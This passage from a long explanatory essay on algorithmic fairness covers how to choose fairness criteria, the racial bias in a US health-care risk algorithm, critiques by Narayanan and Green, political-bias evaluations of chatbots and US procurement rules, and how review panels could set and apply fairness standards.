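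Wong instead borrows a rule that the philosopher Gabriele Badano proposed for setting priorities in healthcare. Under this rule, decision-makers should look for the option that is most acceptable to the people who find it least acceptable. They should also compare the claims of individuals, without letting a general benefit such as efficiency override the claims of the most vulnerable. In the example of 1,000 residents, this rule favours the second version of the tool. Under the first, innocent members of the smaller group are four times as likely to be flagged as those in the other group, while under the second that chance is no higher than 8% for either group.

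The rule gives less guidance when reducing one harm increases another. If the county cuts false positives in group A from 100 to 25 by missing 300 more reoffenders, the people with the strongest objection may be the victims of those reoffenders. Wong accepts that Badano's rule provides no way to choose between competing claims. A panel that adopted it would still have to decide whether being jailed needlessly is worse than being the victim of a crime that detention would have prevented.

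## Is choosing a fairness criterion the wrong question?

A panel that weighs needless detention against preventable crime assumes that the county should be scoring defendants. Someone has already decided what the tool predicts and what happens to the people it flags. Several critics think that much of the injustice lies in these earlier decisions, and that arguing about criteria distracts from them. A US health-care algorithm shows how this can happen.

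### An accurate prediction of the wrong thing

Many US health systems run "high-risk care management" programmes, which give patients with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. The programmes are expensive, so health systems use commercial software to help choose patients. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a widely used one, using data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile of risk for enrolment. It referred those above the 55th to their doctors, who considered whether the programme would help them.

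The algorithm did not use race. It used one year's insurance claims to predict each patient's medical costs in the next year. Its predictions were about equally accurate for Black and white patients, and its score was well calibrated for cost. At the median score, actual costs averaged $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients.

It was not calibrated for health. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients averaged 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure and anaemia than white patients with the same score. The gap arose because Black patients cost about $1,801 less per year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including poverty that makes it harder to get to a doctor, distrust of the health system, and doctors' perceptions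 of Black patients. Whatever the reason, a model that predicts costs accurately will tend to rank a Black patient below an equally ill white one.

To estimate the effect on selection, the researchers ran a simulation. They replaced healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of those automatically identified rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026), in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, attribute this increase to replacing cost with a closer measure of need. But Obermeyer and colleagues tested that change separately, by training three new models that differed only in what they predicted. The table describes the 3% of patients whom each model ranked highest:

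| Prediction target | Black share of the group | Group's share of all costs | Group's share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the target nearly doubled the Black share without any fairness constraint or use of race. The simulation produced a larger increase partly because it used patients' actual health, which a model has to predict.

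### Why the target comes before the criterion

Equalized odds, predictive parity and calibration all compare a system's predictions with Y, the outcome it is meant to predict. These criteria don't show which outcome to use as Y.

Suppose two groups of 100 patients each include 20 people who need extra care. In group A, all 20 have high medical costs. In group B, only 10 do, because the other 10 cannot get appointments. Nobody else in either group has high costs. A model that predicts high costs perfectly will flag 20 people in A and 10 in B.

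If Y is high cost, the model makes no mistakes and meets all three criteria, since perfect prediction is an exception to the impossibility theorems. If Y is need, the same model misses half of the true cases in group B and none in group A. A panel could debate the three criteria for months without discovering this. Checking demographic parity, which ignores Y, would show a gap between the groups but not whether it was justified.

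*Guiding principles to address the impact of algorithm bias* defines an unbiased health algorithm as one in which patients with the same score have the same basic needs. This definition works only because it already specifies the target. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* covers the choice of target in its first stage, model definition and design. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* warns that an ethical review may never consider the target if it begins after developers have trained and validated the model. Ordinary validation would not have exposed the problem either. When the Society of Actuaries compared ten widely used algorithms, including this one, it judged their accuracy by how well they predicted cost.

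Choosing the target also involves a value judgment. Predicting cost made some sense because the programme was partly meant to save money. If the aim is to help the sickest patients, someone still has to decide how to measure sickness. The sickest patients also may not be those who would benefit most from extra help, although health systems assume they are.

### Narayanan's critique

Narayanan, who co-wrote one of the field's main textbooks, makes a broader case against the field in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (2025). He argues that looking for fairness in an algorithm's statistical properties is a category error, because fairness belongs to the whole decision-making system, which includes the institution, the people it judges and the society around them.

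Narayanan imagines a case in which ProPublica found no racial disparity in COMPAS. People could still object to jailing defendants for crimes they might commit, or to using scores that defendants cannot easily challenge. These objections concern what the state owes every defendant, so comparing groups cannot answer them.

An algorithm's statistics may also reveal little about what happens to people. When Kentucky introduced risk assessments for bail, white defendants benefited more than Black defendants. Megan Stevenson, whose research Narayanan cites, traced the difference to how judges responded, which an audit of the scores alone would have missed. Judges in mostly white rural counties became more lenient than judges in racially mixed urban counties, while within each county Black and white defendants saw similar increases in release.

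Narayanan argues that bias audits have let vendors of hiring tools avoid the question of whether their products work. Vendors advertise that their tools have passed these audits but, as far as Narayanan knows, have never let independent auditors test whether the tools predict job performance. Journalists who tested Retorio, which assesses people from video, found that the same video scored much higher after they digitally added a bookshelf or a pair of glasses. Even a tool that scored applicants at random would usually pass a bias audit, because every group would have about the same chance of scoring well.

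Such a tool could still do harm. Narayanan thinks making applicants perform for a machine demeans them, and employers use these tools mainly for lower-paid jobs, such as retail and call-centre work. An audit of one tool cannot detect this unequal burden, because applicants for better-paid jobs rarely take the test. Narayanan's claim about validity rests mostly on a lack of evidence, so some of the tools may work, and the pymetrics study did not settle whether they do.

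Narayanan also objects that the field treats political choices as technical ones. A 2016 investigation found that the areas where Amazon offered free same-day delivery covered white residents at over double the rate for Black residents. Amazon said it had chosen the areas for efficiency and cost. Narayanan considers the result unjust, but asks how much of the country's past injustice Amazon has to remedy, and who gets to decide. Researchers can find a fairness definition to support almost any answer.

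Narayanan would leave such questions to democratic politics, including public debate outside elections. If the public will not accept a criterion, even a brilliant philosophical argument for it will meet fierce resistance. Scholars should therefore try to change public opinion rather than influence decisions directly. Relying on democratic politics would again let a majority decide for a minority.

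The essay credits the fairness movement with some successes. Facebook built a system to reduce disparities in who sees certain advertisements, although Narayanan cites a later outside evaluation as a reason for caution. Amazon scrapped a résumé-screening tool after finding it was biased against women. UK police changed a risk tool because of concerns that it disproportionately flagged people from poorer neighbourhoods. Narayanan thinks none of this would have happened without public scrutiny and, where necessary, legal pressure.

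In these cases, the algorithm itself was much of the problem. In many others, the institution is at fault or people have no way to appeal. The Dutch government resigned in 2021 over a scandal in which an automated system had helped to accuse people of welfare fraud. Equal error rates across groups would not have helped anyone correct a false accusation.

### Green's way around the impossibility theorems

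In *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*, Green (2022) argues that the theorems create a troubling dilemma only when an oppressed group is more likely to have a trait that counts against people, such as a high risk of rearrest, and the decision punishes people for that trait or denies them something because of it. Most work on algorithmic fairness accepts both conditions and looks for the best available trade-off, whereas Green would try to change the conditions.

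The earlier worked example, in which half of group A and a fifth of group B are true cases, shows why Green is dissatisfied with better prediction. A perfect tool would correctly flag 500 people in A and 200 in B, satisfying both equalized odds and predictive parity. But if the county jailed everyone the tool flagged, it would jail two and a half times as many people from group A as from group B. If discrimination had caused group A's higher base rate, the county would be adding to that injustice even though every prediction was correct.

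Green proposes reducing the difference in base rates through better access to education, welfare and affordable housing, all of which have been linked to lower crime. Legislatures could also repeal laws that criminalized certain behaviour in order to subjugate minorities. Separately, officials could make a high score less harmful. Several jurisdictions have stopped seeking pretrial detention for misdemeanours and non-violent felonies, with no increase in reoffending. A county could also offer high-risk defendants support instead of jailing them, so the 100 people in group A whom the original tool wrongly flagged would get help they did not need.

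Algorithms can help with some of these reforms, for example by speeding up the removal of old criminal records. Green would still use the standard criteria where disparities do not reflect a social hierarchy and decisions do not worsen one.

Under this approach, the theorems still apply to whatever difference in base rates remains. Making the consequences less harmful does not always remove the conflict. The health-care programme offered patients help, but it still mattered who got a place. Green accepts that many of the reforms will not be achievable soon and that people will disagree about which inequalities are unjust.

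### Someone still has to set the cut-off

Better schools and housing may take years to reduce crime, while judges have to decide about defendants every day. As long as a county uses risk scores, someone has to choose the score at which it detains people. If officials don't choose one, they may end up using the vendor's default.

Narayanan agrees that the cut-off matters. He describes a survey by Stevenson and Sandra Mayson that asked people to choose between being the victim of certain crimes and spending various periods in jail. The answers implied that even a short time in jail is so harmful that only an extremely high risk of serious crime could justify detention. Stevenson and Mayson concluded that no existing tool can identify people who pose such a risk. Officials who try to set a cut-off may therefore conclude that they should not use the tool for detention at all. Narayanan cautions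 that other methods or assumptions might give different results.

Measuring disparities can also start a reform. Obermeyer and colleagues found the problem with the health-care algorithm by comparing the health of Black and white patients with the same score, which is a test of calibration. When they told the manufacturer, it repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and confirmed the result. At a given score, Black patients had a total of 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. The researchers and the manufacturer then tried a target that combined health and cost, which cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

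Measurement can help with the choice of target too. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* tested a tool called AEquity on the same problem. It could identify the least biased of three possible targets using data on only 1,024 patients. But someone first has to think of the possible targets and collect data on them.

Narayanan can accept much of this reply. The textbook he co-wrote treats fairness criteria as diagnostics that may reveal discrimination in the wider system, never as constraints a model must satisfy. This is close to Fleisher's view that a violation is evidence of unfairness. On either view, the hospital should have asked why the gap in health existed before adjusting anyone's score.

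### What an arbiter would need the power to do

An arbiter who could only choose a criterion might have approved the health-care algorithm, because it was well calibrated for cost. To find the problem, the arbiter would have needed to know what the model predicted and have separate data on patients' health. Obermeyer and colleagues had both, which is rare for outside researchers. Companies may not volunteer such information. Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* reports that eight leading US health insurers declined to comment on the findings.

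Ragnedda and Ruiu propose that auditors of every consequential system ask who defined the problem, who controls the system, who benefits, who bears its errors, and who can contest a decision. They would also let affected communities influence a system's objective before anyone uses it. Some existing frameworks cover parts of this. In one, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology asks organizations to decide whether an AI system is appropriate at all. But Ragnedda and Ruiu point out that some frameworks are voluntary, and others require documentation without making clear who may challenge a system's purpose. If nobody can challenge it, a favourable audit may make a bad objective look legitimate.

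Green argues that the public should decide democratically whether to use algorithms at all, as well as which fairness criterion to apply. Some arbiters lack the authority to reject a system's purpose. An auditor can show that cost is a poor measure of need, and doctors can suggest better ones. But officials who answer to the public should decide whether a public programme aims to save money or to treat the sickest patients. A panel without that authority could still recommend against the system and publish its reasons.

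Before rejecting a system, an arbiter also needs to consider what would replace it. Narayanan cites a 2018 simulation by Kleinberg and others in which using algorithmic predictions for bail decisions reduced crime by up to 24.7% with no change in jailing, or reduced jailing by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime. Green points out that, in practice, risk assessments have not increased pretrial release as much as expected, largely because of how judges respond to them.

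Doctors did little to correct the health-care algorithm. Of the patients enrolled in the programme, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have produced 18.3%, and choosing those with the worst predicted health would have produced 26.9%. These doctors had seen the algorithm's results, so the figures do not show whom they would have chosen without it, which a hospital that dropped the algorithm would need to find out.

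## Who decides what counts as bias in a general-purpose chatbot?

The health-care algorithm only ranked patients for extra help, so researchers could ask whether it ranked them by the right thing. A general-purpose chatbot drafts emails, screens job applicants, explains test results and answers questions about abortion. It runs on a large language model (LLM), a system that learns from huge amounts of text how to write a response to almost any request.

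### Why the usual criteria fit badly

Most classical fairness criteria need a decision, an outcome that shows whether it was right, and a population in which to compare groups. A chatbot that explains the arguments about gun control does not accept or reject anyone. No later event will show whether its answer was correct, and its users could be anywhere.

Anthis, Lum and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs* that each of the main approaches to fairness either has no clear meaning for a general-purpose model or is infeasible in practice.

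A chatbot's results on criteria that compare groups depend on who is in the groups. Suppose a chatbot recommends every applicant with a degree. At one employer, half the men and half the women who apply have degrees, so the impact ratio is 1. At another, 60% of the men and 30% of the women do, so the same rule gives a ratio of 0.5. A county can at least test a risk tool on its own defendants, but a chatbot's developer has no equivalent population to test on.

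Individual fairness needs a measure of how similar two people are, and nobody has one that works for every task a chatbot performs. Counterfactual fairness needs a causal model, which is hard to build even for one task.

Developers also cannot make a language model ignore sensitive traits, because ordinary text is full of information about them. Anthis and colleagues give the example of a sentence in which Alice finds a trip to South America easy because she grew up in Portugal. Without the mention of Portugal, the reader can no longer guess that Alice went to Brazil. Models can also infer an author's age, sex and location from Reddit posts. A trait that should not affect a loan decision may be essential in medicine, so removing it for one purpose can make the model worse for another.

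Two models that are each fair on their own may be unfair when combined. In February 2024, Google's Gemini produced racially diverse images of people in historical settings where nearly everyone had been a white man. Outsiders could not tell how the system had turned a written request into those images.

Anthis and colleagues present this as a conceptual argument, not a mathematical proof, and accept that new frameworks might avoid the problem. Their argument is a reason not to call a model fair in general. If an employer uses a chatbot to screen applicants, there is again a decision and a population, so an auditor can calculate impact ratios as before. Anthis and colleagues recommend testing models in specific uses like this one and want developers to share information about how people use their products.

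### When should a model treat groups differently?

A common test for bias is to change the group mentioned in a request and see whether the answer changes. This assumes that the answer should stay the same, but Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Fairness through Difference Awareness* that it sometimes shouldn't. The military draft in the United States applies to men but not women, so a chatbot that gives the same answer for both when asked whether they can be drafted must be wrong about one of them.

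Wang and colleagues tested ten models on 16,000 questions covering eight scenarios. They distinguish three kinds of test. Descriptive tests cover facts, such as whether the U.S. military draft applies to women. Normative tests cover value judgments, such as whether it is more harmful to call a Muslim person a terrorist than to call a girl one, and correlation tests cover statistical associations. The results showed that difference awareness, the ability to distinguish between groups when it matters, is separate from the kinds of fairness that other tests measure. Existing methods for reducing bias may even weaken this ability.

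*Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, a reply from October 2026, offers another explanation for the poor results. Models may recognize the relevant differences but fall back on equal treatment because it is simpler. In the paper's method, the model first identifies the differences that matter and then makes the decision. Across four sets of tests and ten models, this worked significantly better than doing both in one step.

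A higher score on a descriptive test means the model got more facts right, and anyone can check those facts against the law. On a normative test, it means more of the model's answers match the ones the test writers chose, so the score is useful only to someone who accepts their judgment.

### How OpenAI and Anthropic measure political bias

Political questions raise the same problem, and two companies that build chatbots have responded with their own tests for bias. OpenAI published *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* in October 2025, and Anthropic published *Measuring political bias in Claude* the following month.

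| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | About 500, covering 100 topics from five political angles each | 1,350 pairs covering 150 topics, with opposing views in each pair |
| What counts against a model | Dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, giving political opinions as its own, covering only one side, refusing without good reason | Mainly, helping one side better than the other. Separate measures cover ignoring opposing views and refusing |
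| Grader | OpenAI's GPT-5 thinking | Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| Scale | 0 to 1, lower is better | Percentage, higher is better |

OpenAI reported that its GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower for bias than their predecessors, GPT-4o and o3, whose worst-case scores were 0.107 and 0.138. Even the reference answers OpenAI wrote to illustrate objectivity did not score zero. The models did well on neutral questions and worse on emotionally charged ones, especially those from a liberal viewpoint.

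OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. That figure is low partly because most people ask ChatGPT about things other than politics, so it does not show how often someone who asks about immigration gets a slanted answer.

On Anthropic's main measure, even-handedness, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Meta's Llama 4 66%. Anthropic considers the top four scores similar. It tested Claude, Grok and Llama with their system prompts, the standing instructions a company gives its chatbot, but GPT-5 and Gemini without any. Anthropic found that these instructions can noticeably affect the results, so GPT-5's lower score may not reflect what ChatGPT users see.

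The two tests can disagree because OpenAI's test grades each answer against a standard, while Anthropic's main measure compares two answers with each other. A chatbot that enthusiastically told every user that their own party was right could score as perfectly even-handed on Anthropic's measure, but OpenAI's grader would penalize it for amplifying users' views.

Comparing answers can also make a chatbot look biased when it reports the research accurately. Anthropic's grader checks for equally strong evidence on both sides, but some political claims have much better evidence than their opposites. Anthropic tells Claude to be accurate on every topic, but its even-handedness score does not distinguish justified differences between answers from unjustified ones.

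The choice of headline figure also affects how biased a chatbot appears. Llama 4 was 30 points behind Grok 4 on even-handedness, but it acknowledged opposing views almost as often, in 31% of its responses compared with 34%.

Anthropic used its own model as the grader, which seems an obvious conflict of interest, so it also had GPT-5 grade a sample. The two models agreed on even-handedness 92% of the time, compared with 85% for human graders in a similar exercise. In Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, the largest gap between the two models' grades was for Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes accepted a pair of answers even though one of them sounded helpful and neutral but did not do what the user had asked. The high agreement shows that different models apply the grading instructions in similar ways, but it doesn't show that the instructions, which Anthropic wrote, are fair.

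Anthropic published its requests and grading instructions, so a critic can change them and run the test again. OpenAI's post includes sample requests and a simplified version of its grading instructions.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026 and used in training, describes how the company wants the model to behave. It compares Claude's position to that of a judge, a mediator or a civil servant, who has to serve people on all sides. By default, Claude should give balanced information on contested political questions, use neutral terms and generally keep its opinions on divisive issues to itself. It should also be able to make the best case for a view in terms its supporters would recognize. But it should avoid false balance and say plainly what clear evidence shows, even if some people dislike it. How Claude answers therefore depends on which questions it treats as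 contested, and Anthropic trains the model that makes that judgment.

Users could judge bias instead. In research described by the Stanford Graduate School of Business, the political economist Andrew Hall and two coauthors found that users overwhelmingly perceive some of the most popular models as left-leaning. A small change to the instructions made many models more neutral, and more users trusted the results. Hall suggests that companies and policymakers could use such perceptions to evaluate bias. Users rather than companies would then judge the models, but users can also mistake an unwelcome fact for bias.

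### The US government's definition of neutrality

Fortune (2025) noted that Anthropic publicized its neutrality while the Trump administration was intensifying a campaign against "woke AI". President Trump had signed an executive order on the subject on July 23, 2025, published in the Federal Register as *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025).

The order lets federal agencies buy only LLMs that follow two "Unbiased AI Principles". Truth-seeking requires models to be truthful, put accuracy and objectivity first, and acknowledge uncertainty. Ideological neutrality forbids manipulating responses in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). It also bars developers from intentionally building in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily find out about them.

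There is a reasonable case for parts of the order. It cites one model that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the American Founders, and another that would celebrate the achievements of every race except white people. The first model was inaccurate and the second treated similar requests differently for no good reason, so people with very different politics could object to both. The order also covers only what the government buys, and a vendor can satisfy its neutrality principle by disclosing its system prompt, specifications or evaluations, without finding a perfectly neutral position.

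The definition of DEI is harder to defend. It includes the "incorporation of concepts" such as unconscious bias and systemic racism. Whether these explain a particular disparity is partly a factual question. For instance, Obermeyer and colleagues suggested that one possible reason for the difference in medical costs was how doctors perceived Black patients. A chatbot that repeated this explanation would be reporting research, but an official could read the order as classifying the explanation as dogma. The order doesn't single out any conservative idea this way, so its definition of neutrality favors one side in some of the disputes on which a chatbot is supposed to be neutral.

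Axios reported in October 2025 that it was still unclear how companies could comply (*OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least biased model yet*, 2025). The White House budget director, Vought, responded in December with a memo to agencies, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), which restated the neutrality principle without the words "such as DEI".

The memo sets no test or passing score. Agencies must ask vendors for an acceptable use policy, a summary of the model or its data, guidance for users, and a way for users to report biased outputs. They may also ask for the vendor's own bias evaluations, and the memo suggests pairs of political prompts as one method. A company could therefore support its claim to neutrality with a test it designed and graded. Agencies had until March 11, 2026, to update their procurement policies, and the memo expires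 after two years unless the budget director extends it.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchasing for much of the government, had more trouble turning the principles into a contract. According to the law firm Jenner & Block, the GSA's March draft named DEI and required contractors to make "commercial efforts" to ensure compliance. The June draft removed the reference to DEI but required contractors to "ensure" compliance outright. Many contractors sell or host models that other companies built, and a coalition of contractors said such firms "cannot as a general matter guarantee model neutrality" (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). Palantir asked the GSA to withdraw the whole rule.

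The final version, which took effect on October 19, 2026, is milder. As Will (2026) explains in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, contractors must make "reasonable efforts" to have a model prioritize accuracy and objectivity. The policy no longer bans embedding partisan judgments. The government may still test models for "unsolicited ideological content" and stop using one at any time.

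Critics were relieved by the changes but still had concerns. Will (2026), in *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*, quotes the procurement scholar Jessica Tillipman, who thinks the changes show how unworkable the requirement was. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, supports testing for bias but does not know what "unsolicited ideological content" means. She worries that officials could declare some content ideological and refuse to work with a company that produces it. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thinks the shorter clause leaves less room for political pressure but does not eliminate it.

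The order is still in force. On October 20, the Pentagon told purchasing staff in a memo that compliance is mandatory and gave them adaptable contract templates (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*). The GSA will also have to go through formal rulemaking, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, so the wording of its clause could change again.

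An elected government has a better claim than a company to decide what public money buys. But the officials who enforce neutrality serve an administration with political opponents, and a vague standard lets them or their successors favour their own side.

### Asking the public

In 2023, Anthropic let members of the public choose a chatbot's rules in an experiment called Collective Constitutional AI. With the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, it asked about 1,000 Americans what rules a chatbot should follow. They voted on one another's statements online and could add new ones. Anthropic turned the statements with broad support into a constitution and trained a small model on it. About half of the ideas overlapped with the constitution Anthropic had written itself, but the public's version put more weight on objectivity and impartiality. The model trained on it showed less bias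 on a test of social stereotypes than one trained on Anthropic's version, and was about equally capable.

The method favoured statements that different groups of participants agreed on. This is a sensible way to find common ground, but it leaves out the questions that divide people, where a chatbot most needs guidance. Anthropic also kept control of the process by editing the statements for training and deciding how to use the result. It later added one principle from the experiment, on disability rights, to Claude's constitution.

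In *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents*, Alexander, Li and colleagues (2026) asked the public the narrower question of which biases deserve investigation first. They studied agents, which are models that make choices and carry out tasks for people. They had GPT-5.4 write everyday scenarios with two reasonable options, such as giving a feverish child medicine or calling a nurse. For each group, defined by race, gender identity or political ideology, the model played 20 different characters and chose an option for each one.

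The researchers measured a disparity by subtracting the lowest group's rate from the highest group's. In one scenario, 25% of the very conservative characters filled in the census online, compared with 100% of every other ideological group, a disparity of 75 percentage points. The study found 506 scenarios with statistically significant disparities. When a scenario showed none, the researchers could generate another, so the total does not show how common such bias is. When they ran 306 of the scenarios on two other companies' models, the groups usually ranked in the same order.

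Next, 500 US adults compared pairs of those 306 cases and chose which case in each pair deserved priority for review, making 8,010 choices in total. For political ideology, larger disparities tended to get somewhat higher priority (a correlation of 0.26, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). For race and gender identity, the correlations were 0.04 and 0.06, so the size of the disparity made almost no difference.

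Participants had some good reasons for this. They prioritized decisions with higher stakes, and a small disparity in health care may well matter more than a large one in name tags. They also prioritized cases in which every character in a group chose the same option, a pattern that stereotyping might produce.

Many participants also dismissed choices for a worse reason, which was that they found them believable. They treated the choices as facts about real groups, although the instructions explained that they came from an AI simulation. A crowd can therefore easily overlook a stereotype that most of its members share. In one case, female characters were more likely than male ones to set off an outdoor siren when a stranger came to the door. One participant objected that this made women look fearful, while another thought it was realistic. In another case, every non-binary character made their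 own name tag instead of taking a preprinted one. That case ranked 276th out of 306, and cases about gender identity had the lowest priority overall.

Individuals also disagreed a great deal. When different people saw the same pair, they made the same choice 52.9% of the time, barely more than the 50% expected by chance. Their combined choices were more informative, with 70 cases clearly above or below average, compared with about 17 when the researchers shuffled the choices at random. The participants were not a representative sample, and about twice as many called themselves liberal as conservative.

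Alexander and colleagues recommend including people from the groups the cases portray, and recording minority objections alongside the ranking. They would use the ranking to guide further investigation and leave someone else to judge whether a disparity is harmful.

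## How could a mixed review panel reach a decision?

A panel of technical experts, ethicists, officials and affected people could judge which disparities are harmful, since each member knows things the others do not. But if they simply vote on whether a tool is fair, they may be answering different questions. One may doubt the data, while another may object to jailing anyone because of a prediction.

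### The parts of a fairness ruling

Splitting the ruling into parts makes such differences visible. A panel considering a risk tool for pretrial detention would have nine things to settle:

| Part | Question | What the answer mainly requires |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Should the county use risk scores to detain people? | Public authority |
| Prediction target | Is a new arrest a good enough stand-in for a new crime? | Technical skill and local knowledge |
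| Groups | Which groups should the auditor compare? | Moral judgment and local knowledge |
| Comparability | Which differences between two defendants justify different treatment? | Moral judgment |
| Criterion | What should be equal between the groups? | Moral judgment |
| Tolerance | How large a gap is acceptable? | Moral judgment and technical skill |
| Measurement | Which data and methods should the auditor use? | Technical skill |
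| Verdict | Does the tool meet the standard? | Technical skill, once the panel has settled the rest |
| Appeal | Who can challenge the ruling, and who can reverse it? | Public authority |

Some parts of the panel's decision need more than one kind of knowledge. A statistician can compare arrest records with surveys of crime victims, but a local defence lawyer may know that police patrol one neighbourhood far more than another.

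Deciding how large a gap between groups to tolerate is a statistical question as well as a moral one. Suppose a tool flags 500 people in one group and 200 in another, and each flag has an 80% chance of being right in either group. In about one sample out of twenty, chance alone would produce a gap of more than 6.6 percentage points in the share of correct flags. A panel that allowed a gap of only five points would therefore fail some tools that are equally reliable for both groups.

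### Declaring the standard before seeing the results

Jafta, Fabris-Rotelli and colleagues (2026), in *A fairness threshold is not a portable standard*, propose a way to divide this work. The team, statisticians and a philosopher at the University of Pretoria, designed it for decisions in which location matters, such as lending and policing. It has six steps:

1. The regulator, together with experts in the field and affected people, declares who is comparable to whom and justifies each feature used in the comparison.
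2. The regulator declares what a fair world would look like, including how much results may vary between areas for legitimate reasons.
3. The auditor estimates where the protected group lives and how location affects people's records, without using the decisions under audit.
4. The auditor calculates the disparity between comparable people and how uncertain it is.
5. The auditor simulates the declared fair world in the same city and checks whether the actual disparity is unusually large.
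6. The auditor reports the verdict along with the declarations behind it.

The regulator has to finish the first two steps before anyone examines the outcomes. Otherwise it could adjust the standard to get the verdict it wanted. Jafta and colleagues compare this to registering a clinical trial in advance.

The declarations involve moral choices. By default, the auditor removes whatever part of a person's record is explained by location. Removing it makes sense if a bank would otherwise penalize people for living in a poor neighbourhood, but not if an insurer is pricing flood risk. A regulator that disagrees with the default has to say so in step 1.

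The proposed measure is based on pairs of people with similar merits who live in different areas. A pair counts against the system if the person from the area with more members of the protected group gets the worse result. Some pairs will turn out this way by chance, so even a fair system scores above zero, by an amount that depends on who lives in each area.

Jafta and colleagues simulated hundreds of cities, most with 800 residents, to see what happens when an auditor skips a step. They made the decisions fair in some cities and unfair in others. In many cities, results also clustered by area for harmless reasons. A sound audit should wrongly flag about 5% of fair cities.

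Without a proper declaration of the fair world, an auditor might assume that only merit affects results. In the simulation, an auditor who assumed this flagged 15.9% of fair cities, compared with 5.3% when using the true fair world. More data increased the error rate, which rose in further simulations from 11.0% with 400 residents to 21.4% with 1,600. But a regulator can also allow too much local variation. One moderate setting caught 46.6% of unfair cities, while a looser one caught only 14.6% because much of the discrimination counted as legitimate.

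Skipping step 5 means using a threshold set elsewhere. A threshold set in cities without harmless clustering wrongly flagged 21.0% of fair cities with such clustering, even when the auditor knew the true make-up of each area. Calibrating the audit to each city reduced this to 6.2%. When the auditor had to estimate the make-up, as in real life, calibration reduced false alarms from 9.2% to 3.4%, but it also reduced the share of unfair cities caught from 27.4% to 22.4%.

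Jafta and colleagues chose two of the simulated cities to illustrate the problem:

| | City with a fair system | City with an unfair system |
|---|---|---|
| Disparity score | 0.0468 | 0.0405 |
| Average score a fair system would get there | 0.0455 | 0.0363 |
| The city's own threshold | 0.0508 | 0.0396 |
| Verdict using its own threshold | Not flagged | Flagged |
| Verdict using the borrowed threshold of 0.0441 | Flagged | Not flagged |

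The borrowed threshold gets both cities wrong.

The realistic audit catches only about one unfair city in five, so a favourable result is weak evidence of fairness. The measure also misses any disadvantage that does not follow where the protected group lives. Jafta and colleagues say that regulators could adopt the procedure without this measure, and recommend also reporting the verdict under slightly stricter and looser declarations.

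Fixed limits can mislead a county even without any maps. In the earlier worked example, halving group A's base rate would cut the gap in false positive rates from 15 points to less than two, although the tool's flags would be no more reliable. The tool would fail a five-point limit copied from another county at the original base rate but pass it at the halved rate.

### Which reasons should count?

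The protocol gives the declarations to regulators and affected people but does not tell them how to agree. Wong adapts a framework for this called accountability for reasonableness, which Norman Daniels and James Sabin developed for healthcare. No health system can pay for every treatment, and reasonable people disagree about priorities. Daniels and Sabin therefore ask what would make a decision legitimate even to those who lose by it. Wong sees the same problem in the choice between fairness criteria, and applies their four conditions:

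- Publicity: decision-makers publish the fairness measure and their reasons for choosing it. Wong adds that they must explain in plain language what the system will do and which groups will gain or lose.
- Relevance: the reasons must be ones that "fair-minded" people, who want terms that everyone can justify to one another, accept as relevant. Including many kinds of stakeholders helps to test this.
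- Revision and appeals: people can challenge the decision, and decision-makers reconsider it when new evidence or arguments appear.
- Enforcement: a public body makes sure that decision-makers, including private companies, meet the other three conditions.

Northpointe partly met the publicity condition when it answered ProPublica by explaining which measure it used and why.

The relevance condition is the weakest of the four. Critics object that Daniels and Sabin never define "fair-minded" and only compare fair-minded people to footballers who accept the rules because the rules make for a better game. A panel can't use this comparison to decide which reasons to exclude.

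In *If You're a Rawlsian, How Come You're So Close to Utilitarianism*, Badano (2017) adds that almost anything can count as relevant. His example is NICE, the British body that recommends which treatments the National Health Service should fund. Over time, NICE has added considerations such as the severity of a disease and the needs of disadvantaged groups to its calculations of cost-effectiveness. Without a rule for weighing them, its members must rely on intuition. Since people cannot fully explain their intuitions, habit or a vested interest can influence the result unnoticed. A fairness panel would face the same risk if it listed accuracy, public safety and past discrimination as relevant without saying how to weigh them.

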